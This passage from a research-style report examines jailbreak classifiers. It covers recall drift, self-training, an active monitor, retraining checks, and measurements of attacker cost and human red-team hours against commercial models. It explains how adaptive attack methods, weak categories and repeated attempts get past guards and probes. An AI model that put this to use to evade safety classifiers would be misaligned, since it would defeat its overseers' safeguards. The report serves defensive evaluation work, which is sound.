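| Retrained on human labels, whole period | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained on its own labels, whole period | 99.8% | 99.7% |
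| Retrained on its own labels, last month | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The paper's summary figures both use a 0.1% false-positive rate but compare different things. The rise in misses from 0.2% to 5.5% is from the start of the period to the last month. The abstract's improvement from 4% to 0.3% compares averages over the whole period, 4% for the fixed classifier and 0.3% for the retrained one. At a 1% false-positive rate, those averages are 2.0% and 0.2%.

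An operator who allowed 1% false positives would therefore have seen much less decline, but ten times as many false alarms. The fixed classifier's averages are also uncertain by about two points either way, based on ten runs with different random seeds. The retrained versions' averages varied by less than a tenth of a point.

### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Labelling every prompt by hand each week would be too expensive for a large service. Piet and colleagues used self-training instead:

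1. People label the first month's prompts, and the developer trains a classifier on them.
2. The classifier labels the next week's prompts as attack or benign.
3. The developer adds those prompts to the training data, treats the labels as correct, and trains a new classifier on everything collected so far.
4. The new classifier labels the following week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

This works if each week's attacks resemble earlier ones closely enough for the current classifier to label them correctly. For example, if a familiar role-play template comes back with a new persona, the classifier flags it because the rest of the wording is the same, and retraining then associates the new persona with attacks. If a later template keeps the persona but changes the wording, the classifier can use the persona to catch it.

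Retraining a classifier on its own labels fails when an attack shares nothing with earlier ones. The classifier labels the attack benign, and retraining on that label makes the mistake more likely to persist. Retraining more often doesn't help, because no step supplies the correct label.

Self-training matched human labels only under favourable conditions. The table shows recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

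| Set-up | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | 97.8% | not tested |
| Smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
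| Llama with only its final layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In four of the six rows, the self-trained classifier did slightly worse than one that was never retrained. But at a 0.3% false-positive rate, the classifier that started with one week of labels and retrained weekly did better than the fixed one (97.3% against 95.5%). Piet and colleagues ran these variations only once, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. Human labels kept recall above 99% in every set-up where the team tried them. The self-trained versions used the same prompts, so wrong labels must account for most of the gap between self-training and human labeling.

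### Testing what a suspected jailbreak does

Piet and colleagues' second method, active monitoring, looks for new attacks by their effects. It starts when a moderation filter marks a model's reply as harmful. A language model then separates the user's prompt into a template and the harmful question inside it, which it does correctly about 95% of the time. The system puts ten other harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, into the template and sends each resulting prompt to a small model, Mistral 7B, which normally refuses all ten questions. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the system labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

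Counting types of harm, and not just harmful replies, accounts for a common problem with long prompts, where the model may ignore the new question and answer the original one again. All ten replies would then be harmful in the same way.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and missed 4.1%. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.1% as the recall.) The paper's summary table compares the monitor's 4.1% miss rate with the retrained classifier's 0.2%, but the classifier's figure covers all jailbreak attempts. The monitor missed 18.5% of all attempts.

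The monitor's advantage appeared with attacks absent from the dataset. Piet and colleagues generated 1,200 prompts with adversarial suffixes and 1,600 with AutoDAN, and about three-quarters produced harmful replies. Of those successful prompts, the monitor caught 79% of the suffix attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks. The retrained classifier caught only 14% and 10%, although it had caught 99.7% of the attacks in the dated test. The new prompts came from only 24 suffixes and 32 AutoDAN texts, so the percentages are less certain than the totals suggest.

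The monitor needs ten extra model replies for every suspicious exchange and can't start until the main model has produced harmful text. It also misses jailbreaks written for a single question, because they don't work with other questions. It wrongly flags some harmless prompts containing words such as "wound", and some plain harmful requests that Mistral will answer without a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues think it has too many false positives to label training data automatically, and suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for an analyst. The analyst could then generate variants for training, as Peng and colleagues did from single examples.

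Running the monitor on everything the classifier passed raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. The classifier had missed only about eight jailbreaks in the whole dataset, so this test provides little evidence of how well the two methods work together.

### How far the 2023 results apply

JailbreaksOverTime includes only single messages that people wrote by hand and that work with many different harmful questions. It leaves out conversations that escalate, attacks written by programs and prompt injections in outside documents. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the classifier and don't change their prompts to get past it.

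The heavy reuse of templates probably makes retraining look better than it would on more varied attacks. Once a template enters the simulation, it can reappear for months with new questions. After a classifier that retrains weekly recognises a template once, it can detect later copies more easily. Benign and malicious prompts also come from different sources, so the classifier could separate them partly by style, a problem Fomin found in other collections.

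More recent evidence comes from Sangfor, whose guard went into production on March 30, 2026. Ming and colleagues report that by June the company had found 15 kinds of threat that it needed to add. Its automated system handled 14 of them, and staff took over the other, an attack in rarely used languages, after the system failed on it twice. For the six threats the paper describes in detail, each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by the old manual process. These threats show that a live guard can develop important gaps within three months, but not what share of all attacks it missed, because Sangfor chose them for having got past the guard.

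Other security fields have longer records. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a malware classifier on three months of data and tested it on each later month of a 14-month collection. The classifier's AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate produced 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to as much as 18% of a month's samples. The classifier caught 70% to 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families. Monthly retraining raised recall in the last two months from 96.2% to 99.5%.

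*DRIFT* (2026) found a faster decline in detectors of web domains that malware generates automatically. Even detectors trained on data from as late as 2023 got much worse within one or two years, so yearly retraining helped only briefly. Jailbreaks may change faster or slower than either kind of malware, but the malware results suggest tracking the false-positive rate separately from detection of the newest attacks.

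### Noticing the decline without labels

Operators rarely learn the correct labels for live prompts, so they may not notice when recall falls. They can watch for changes in the classifier's scores instead. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm of this kind on streams that switched from 500 harmless prompts to 300 that were mostly harmful. The alarm detected the switch in 86.8% of trials, after about 40 prompts on average with the shorter of two monitoring windows. In live traffic, where perhaps one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a new kind of attack would hardly change the overall scores. Leong also found that ordinary mixed traffic multiplied false alarms by 5.4 unless the alarm was recalibrated on similar traffic.

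Qian and colleagues' method for spotting unfamiliar attack sources avoids the problem of rare attacks by assuming that the incoming prompts are already known to be attacks. After an alarm, it sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. Qian and colleagues report that adding it to MTK or Prompt Guard 2 raised the share of successful jailbreaks sent to review by 7 to 10 percentage points.

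Alarms that look for unusual text can also miss attacks. AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues' classifier, updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. When Ming and colleagues tested it on false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice, the update never triggered because those prompts read like ordinary text. Sangfor therefore also relies on customer reports and its own security staff.

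### Testing a retraining loop

A developer who retrains a classifier regularly needs to test each new version on old attacks, new attacks and benign traffic. In the 2026 SecWest conference talk *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes such a process. AI agents keep generating attacks against the live classifier. The attacks it misses and the legitimate prompts it wrongly blocks go into the next round of training. The new version replaces the old one only if recall does not drop and false positives stay within a set limit.

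The old attacks belong in a test set that stays the same from version to version and never enters the training data. They are worth keeping because many still work. Huang and colleagues found that eleven known jailbreak methods generally succeed less often on newer models, which gives attackers a reason to look for new ones. But when *LLMail-Inject* (2025) replayed prompt injections from a past contest on models that weren't in the contest, the injections succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 22% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

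Each new version of a classifier needs testing on every earlier attack category, a design that *Retrofit* (2025) describes for malware classifiers. Yang and colleagues updated one copy of AdaptiveGuard on ten attacks in turn, and it caught an average of 98% to 100% of them, depending on when they stopped each update. But they tested it on each attack just after training it on that attack, so the result doesn't show whether it still caught the first attack after being trained on the tenth.

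New attacks belong in a fresh set, collected after the current classifier's training data. The developer should run the current classifier on this set before retraining, because that gives the best available estimate of how it will handle the next new attack. The developer can then train on part of the set, test the new version on the rest, and add the tested part to the frozen set. Dividing the set by template is safest because it keeps copies of one template from appearing in both parts.

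The developer then resets the threshold on recent benign traffic and applies a rule such as this one, where δ is the largest acceptable drop:

- the false-positive rate on other recent benign prompts is within budget;
- recall on every old category is at least its previous value minus δ;
- recall on the new category reaches a set target.

Sangfor's minimum F1 score of 95 on a new threat doesn't limit false positives directly. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, a guard that caught every attack could wrongly flag 10% of the benign prompts and still score above 95. Sangfor's published false-positive rates are much lower than this, but a separate limit would guarantee that they stay low. Its 5-point limit on drops compares each version only with the one before, so a category could lose 4 points in each of five rounds and pass every time. Comparing each version with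 the best earlier one would prevent this.

Small drops in recall may also be due to chance. Suppose that, of the 500 frozen prompts in a category, the old version catches 15 that the new one misses, and the new version catches 5 that the old one misses. Recall has fallen by 2 points. If the versions were equally good, a drop at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. Across twenty such categories, the chance of at least one such drop would be about one in three, so a developer who set δ below 2 points would often reject a version that was no worse.

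## Does higher recall on a dataset mean more protection against a determined attacker?

Higher recall does not necessarily mean more protection, because recall is an average over a fixed list of prompts, while a determined attacker chooses which prompts to send and can try again after a failure. If the gain is in categories the attacker doesn't need, recall can rise by several points without making a jailbreak any harder.

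Most of the tests described so far are static tests, which run a fixed list of prompts written without reference to the classifier. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the classifier blocks. To measure protection against an adaptive attacker, researchers record how much time or money testers need to find a reliable jailbreak.

### The average and the weakest category

Suppose a test set has 20 attack categories of equal size. A classifier catches 98% of the attacks in 19 of them and 20% in the last. Its average recall is

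(19 × 98 + 20) ÷ 20 = 94.1%

Someone who picks prompts at random from this test set gets 5.9% of them past the classifier, but an attacker who has found the weak category gets 80% through. The earlier results for single categories showed that real classifiers can have gaps this wide.

Now suppose the developer has time for one improvement.

| Improvement | Average recall | Share passing in the weakest category |
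|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 80% |
| Raise the 19 strong categories from 98% to 100% | 96.0% | 80% |
| Raise the weak category from 20% to 60% | 96.1% | 40% |

The two improvements look almost identical in the average, but only one of them does anything about the attacker who has found the gap. The reason is that the share of attacks getting through depends on the mix of attacks:

share getting through = w₁(1 − r₁) + w₂(1 − r₂) + … + wₖ(1 − rₖ)

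Here rᵢ is the recall on category i and wᵢ is the share of prompts in that category. The developer sets the weights when building the test set, but attackers set them once the classifier is in use.

An attacker must first find the weak category, which may take little work. If they send one prompt from each of the 20 categories and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁹ × 0.2, or 86%.

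Developers can report the lowest category's recall next to the average, which would expose the gap in this example but not a weakness in a category that the test set leaves out, or a weak spot inside a category with good recall overall. Restricting the classifier to one dangerous topic doesn't remove the problem either. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, built a classifier solely to stop a model from helping someone make a bomb. It did better than existing defences on some measures, but they still broke it.

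### Repeated attempts

Even a classifier with no weak category lets some attacks through, and an attacker may need only one. If every attempt has the same chance of being caught and the attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one of n attempts passes = 1 − rⁿ

where r is recall. With 95% recall and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

| Recall | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
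|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

These are the chances of getting past the classifier, which are higher than the chances of getting a harmful answer.

Real attempts are not independent. If someone sends the same prompt 50 times to a classifier that always gives the same text the same score, all 50 attempts get the same result, and the chance of success stays at 5%. A classifier tends to treat rewordings of one template alike, so the chance that at least one of 50 rewordings succeeds is somewhere between 5% and 92%. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so their overall chance of success could be higher than the formula gives.

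Account bans make an attack more expensive by limiting the number of attempts, even though the classifier is no better. Suppose an operator closes an account after its third flagged prompt. At 95% recall, an attacker has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting a prompt through before the ban. To get back to a 92% chance, the attacker would need about 17 accounts, each of which may require a new phone number or payment card.

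Bans can also hit harmless users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of benign prompts, a person who sends 1,000 of them has about an 8% chance of getting at least three flags. An operator would therefore want to count only recent flags, or have someone review an account before closing it. A ban by one company also doesn't stop an attacker from using another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others.

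### One guard against two attack methods

A developer can also test a classifier against a program that actively searches for ways past it. This is harder to pass than a fixed list of prompts, but the result can still depend heavily on the program. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards against two automated attack methods, an evolutionary search and a language-model attacker, which both took account of the safeguard they faced. They used 100 harmful requests and ran every combination three times.

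One of the safeguards was a guard model with 8 billion parameters that checks both prompts and replies.

| | Evolutionary search | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate prompts evaluated per request (median) | 720 | 24 |
| Attack success with no safeguard | 74% | 22% |
| Attack success against the guard | 3% | 19% |

The guard cut the evolutionary search's success rate from 74% to 3%, while the next-best safeguard cut it only to 65%. But with a thirtieth of the search budget, the language-model attacker succeeded in 58 of 300 attempts (19%) against the guard, compared with 67 (22%) when there was no safeguard, so the guard made little measurable difference to it. This comparison may understate the guard's effect, because Alotaibi and Ahmed describe starting searches against a safeguard from prompts that had already worked without one.

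The language-model attacker did better than the evolutionary search only against the guard. Against each of the other six safeguards, it did worse by 46 to 68 percentage points, as might be expected with so much less searching. The two methods also got past the guard on mostly different attempts. Of the 64 attempts that succeeded with either method, only 3 succeeded with both.

A safeguard's measured strength is its performance on the prompts that one attack method produces. Another method produces different prompts, which may lack the features the safeguard relies on. This is even clearer for the other safeguards. The table gives the share of prompts that four of them blocked.

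| Safeguard | Plain harmful requests | Requests with one fixed suffix | Prompts from the evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Linear probe, middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Linear probe, early layer | 21% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who tested the text filter only on the suffix attack would report perfect recall. On a conventional test, the middle-layer probe distinguished plain harmful requests from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the evolutionary search optimised against it.

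These results also depend on the model under attack, Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it because they could not compare safeguard failures on a model that attacks seldom break. When they repeated the evolutionary search on Llama 2, which refuses more readily, it succeeded only 15% of the time with no safeguard and 1% against the guard. A modern commercial model could give different figures. The study also covers only single messages and two attack methods, so it is better evidence that a guard's strength can fail to carry over than of how often this happens.

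The Llama 2 test shows another way recall can mislead. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on the same 800 adversarial prompts. The middle-layer probe blocked 64% of them but made almost no difference to the number of harmful answers, because Llama 2 would have refused nearly all the prompts it blocked. A simple filter for odd-looking tokens blocked only 37%, but it prevented more harmful answers because many of the prompts it blocked would have worked.

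A developer also can't work out the combined strength of several safeguards by measuring each one separately. With the guard removed, the results for the other six safeguards on Vicuna implied that 47% of attacks would get past all of them, but 57% got through when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the combined system. With the guard included, 2% of the evolutionary search's attacks succeeded, but the system refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts.

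### The price of a reliable jailbreak

If recall depends so much on which prompts the tester picks, an alternative is to measure what an attacker has to spend. In principle, this is the cost of the cheapest attack that works well enough:

cost to break = min { cost(a) : success(a) ≥ s }

where a is any possible attack and s is the success rate the attacker needs. No tester can try every attack. A successful test therefore gives an upper limit on the true cost, since a cheaper attack may exist. A test that finds nothing gives a lower limit, but only for an attacker who searches in the same way.

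Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, applied this idea to commercial models in July 2026. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They generated 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. An attack had to pass two small screening tests before they ran it on all 72 requests in a domain.

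| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert's choices produced universal attacks far more often than random ones did. For Grok 4.5, 77% of attacks were universal with the expert's choices, compared with 6% with random choices. The expert did not tailor the choices to any particular model, so an attacker who did could probably do even better.

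The results by domain resemble the example of the 20 categories. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where they put the cost at more than $14,200. In the other four domains, they estimated that an attacker who stopped at the first reliable jailbreak would spend $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini. (FAR.AI's announcement says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain, which the biology result contradicts. It also gives $24 for cyber. That appears to be a simple average, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, while the $206 estimate also allows for near-duplicates and for the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable.)

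The expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, an earlier version, and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. Testing only biology would have shown a great improvement, even though an attacker interested in explosives would have found the new model no harder to break.

The figure of $14,200 also applies to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain. It comes from a statistical rule for events that never occur in a sample. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, and the figure is roughly the cost of finding one working attack at that rate. It doesn't cover attacks that these combinations could never produce. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks and left out all methods that adapt to the live model, partly because running them at this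 scale would have cost too much.

The prices are more useful for comparing models than as amounts anyone would pay. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and changing the assumptions in the cost formula altered the dollar figures but not the order of the models. The automatic judge missed 24% of the replies that human reviewers considered successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of the others as successful, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher. Nobody checked whether the answers were scientifically correct. Timm and colleagues attacked complete products, so their results reflect safety training and every filter together and can't be converted into the recall of any one classifier.

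### Hours of human effort

Anthropic has published tests of its Constitutional Classifiers both on prompt datasets and against human attackers. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one approach that gets detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of them got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model, and under a stricter standard nobody got more than six. One report looked like a success at first, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in how they had deployed the classifier, which testing the classifier on a list of prompts would not have found.

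The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version. In an automated test, this version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty nevertheless found one universal jailbreak for the first generation of the system. A system can therefore stop more than 95% of the attacks in a dataset and still have a gap that one person can use repeatedly.

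Cunningham and colleagues repeated the human tests on four later set-ups, this time with eight questions. They counted a serious weakness when an attack produced answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
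| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | None in the bounty |
| Final system, with a linear probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | None |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final system had been as weak as the oldest one, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payment scheme between some tests, which could have affected how hard people tried.

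The third row of the table shows how much the results depend on who is testing. No bounty participant found an attack that answered all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. For the final system, the testers spent about 1,736 hours, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find. These figures describe what those testers could do in that time, but they are still closer to what an operator wants to know than recall is, because the testers could choose their own attacks and learn from failure.

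The UK government's AI Security Institute also measures expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than 7 hours in the other. The Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail result would have shown no difference. The time needed rose fortyfold, but this figure comes from one successful attack on each system, and a different expert might have been faster or slower.

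Protection was also uneven across topics. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the Institute's researchers, reports that finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. The technology news site The Decoder reports that in a later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Institute developed a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking how effective the final version was.

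In published work, adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken defences that did well on fixed tests. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

### The case for static tests

Static tests are still worth running. They cost little, and anyone with the prompts can repeat them. A developer can run one on every new version of a classifier, which would be impractical with a test that takes 1,700 hours of human work. Static tests also make comparisons between versions fairer, because each version is tested on the same prompts. In a human test, a difference in results may come from the testers' skill, luck or pay.

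Static tests are good at finding known weaknesses, which matter because many attackers use what is already available. The 10-minute jailbreak in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison used a publicly known weakness, which a static test with an up-to-date list could have caught before release. FAR.AI notes in its announcement that some of its successful attacks used building blocks a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. The logs that Talos studied and the heavy reuse of templates in JailbreaksOverTime also suggest that much misuse involves little invention. Recall on a current collection of forum prompts is a reasonable measure of protection against someone who copies such a prompt and gives up when it fails.

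Static tests can also confirm a repair. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way to make it write code for exploiting software flaws. According to the security company F5, the model returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. That figure is recall on one known technique, so it is the right measure of whether the repair worked but gives little information about other techniques.

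A poor result on a static test is more conclusive than a good one. If a classifier misses most of the prompts in a public collection, and those prompts work on the underlying model, an attacker needs no skill to get past it. If it catches them all, an attacker may still get past it with a different prompt. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails their standard lacks defences other companies already use, but that a model that passes is not necessarily secure.

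Low-effort attacks can even indicate where high-effort ones will succeed. Timm and colleagues compared the success of random and expert-chosen attacks on Grok and Gemini in each of five domains. Both kinds of attack ranked the ten combinations of model and domain in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). The expert did much better, but mostly where random attacks had already done well. This may not hold for stronger models, on which the random attacks found no universal jailbreaks.

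### Using both kinds of test

Cunningham and colleagues compared designs for their system on a static set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, excluding those from any tester whose work had gone into the training data. This let them try many combinations of probes and classifiers with little effort. They then gave the finished system to human testers, who could look for weaknesses that the static set did not cover.

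When a developer has both results, a disagreement between them is informative.

| | Testers break the system quickly | Testers need a long time |
|---|---|---|
| **High recall on the static test** | The prompt list probably lacks the attacks that work | The classifier handles known attacks, and new ones are hard to find |
| **Low recall on the static test** | Known attacks may be enough | Something else, such as the model's own refusals, may be stopping the attacks |

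Results from human testers, like recall, need to be reported with a false-positive rate, so testers should attack the system at the threshold it will use in deployment.

The developer can add successful attacks from the human test to the old attacks it runs on every new version. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each newly discovered jailbreak into a reusable template for this purpose. Human testers can then look for other weaknesses.

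Measuring both recall and the time testers need to find a jailbreak can also show whether a new category of training data has made attacks harder. Suppose that training on encoded prompts raises recall on them from 72% to 92%. If several testers of similar skill need about three hours to find a reliable jailbreak for either the old or the new version, they are probably using another kind of attack. The developer can use their successful prompts to decide which category to work on next.
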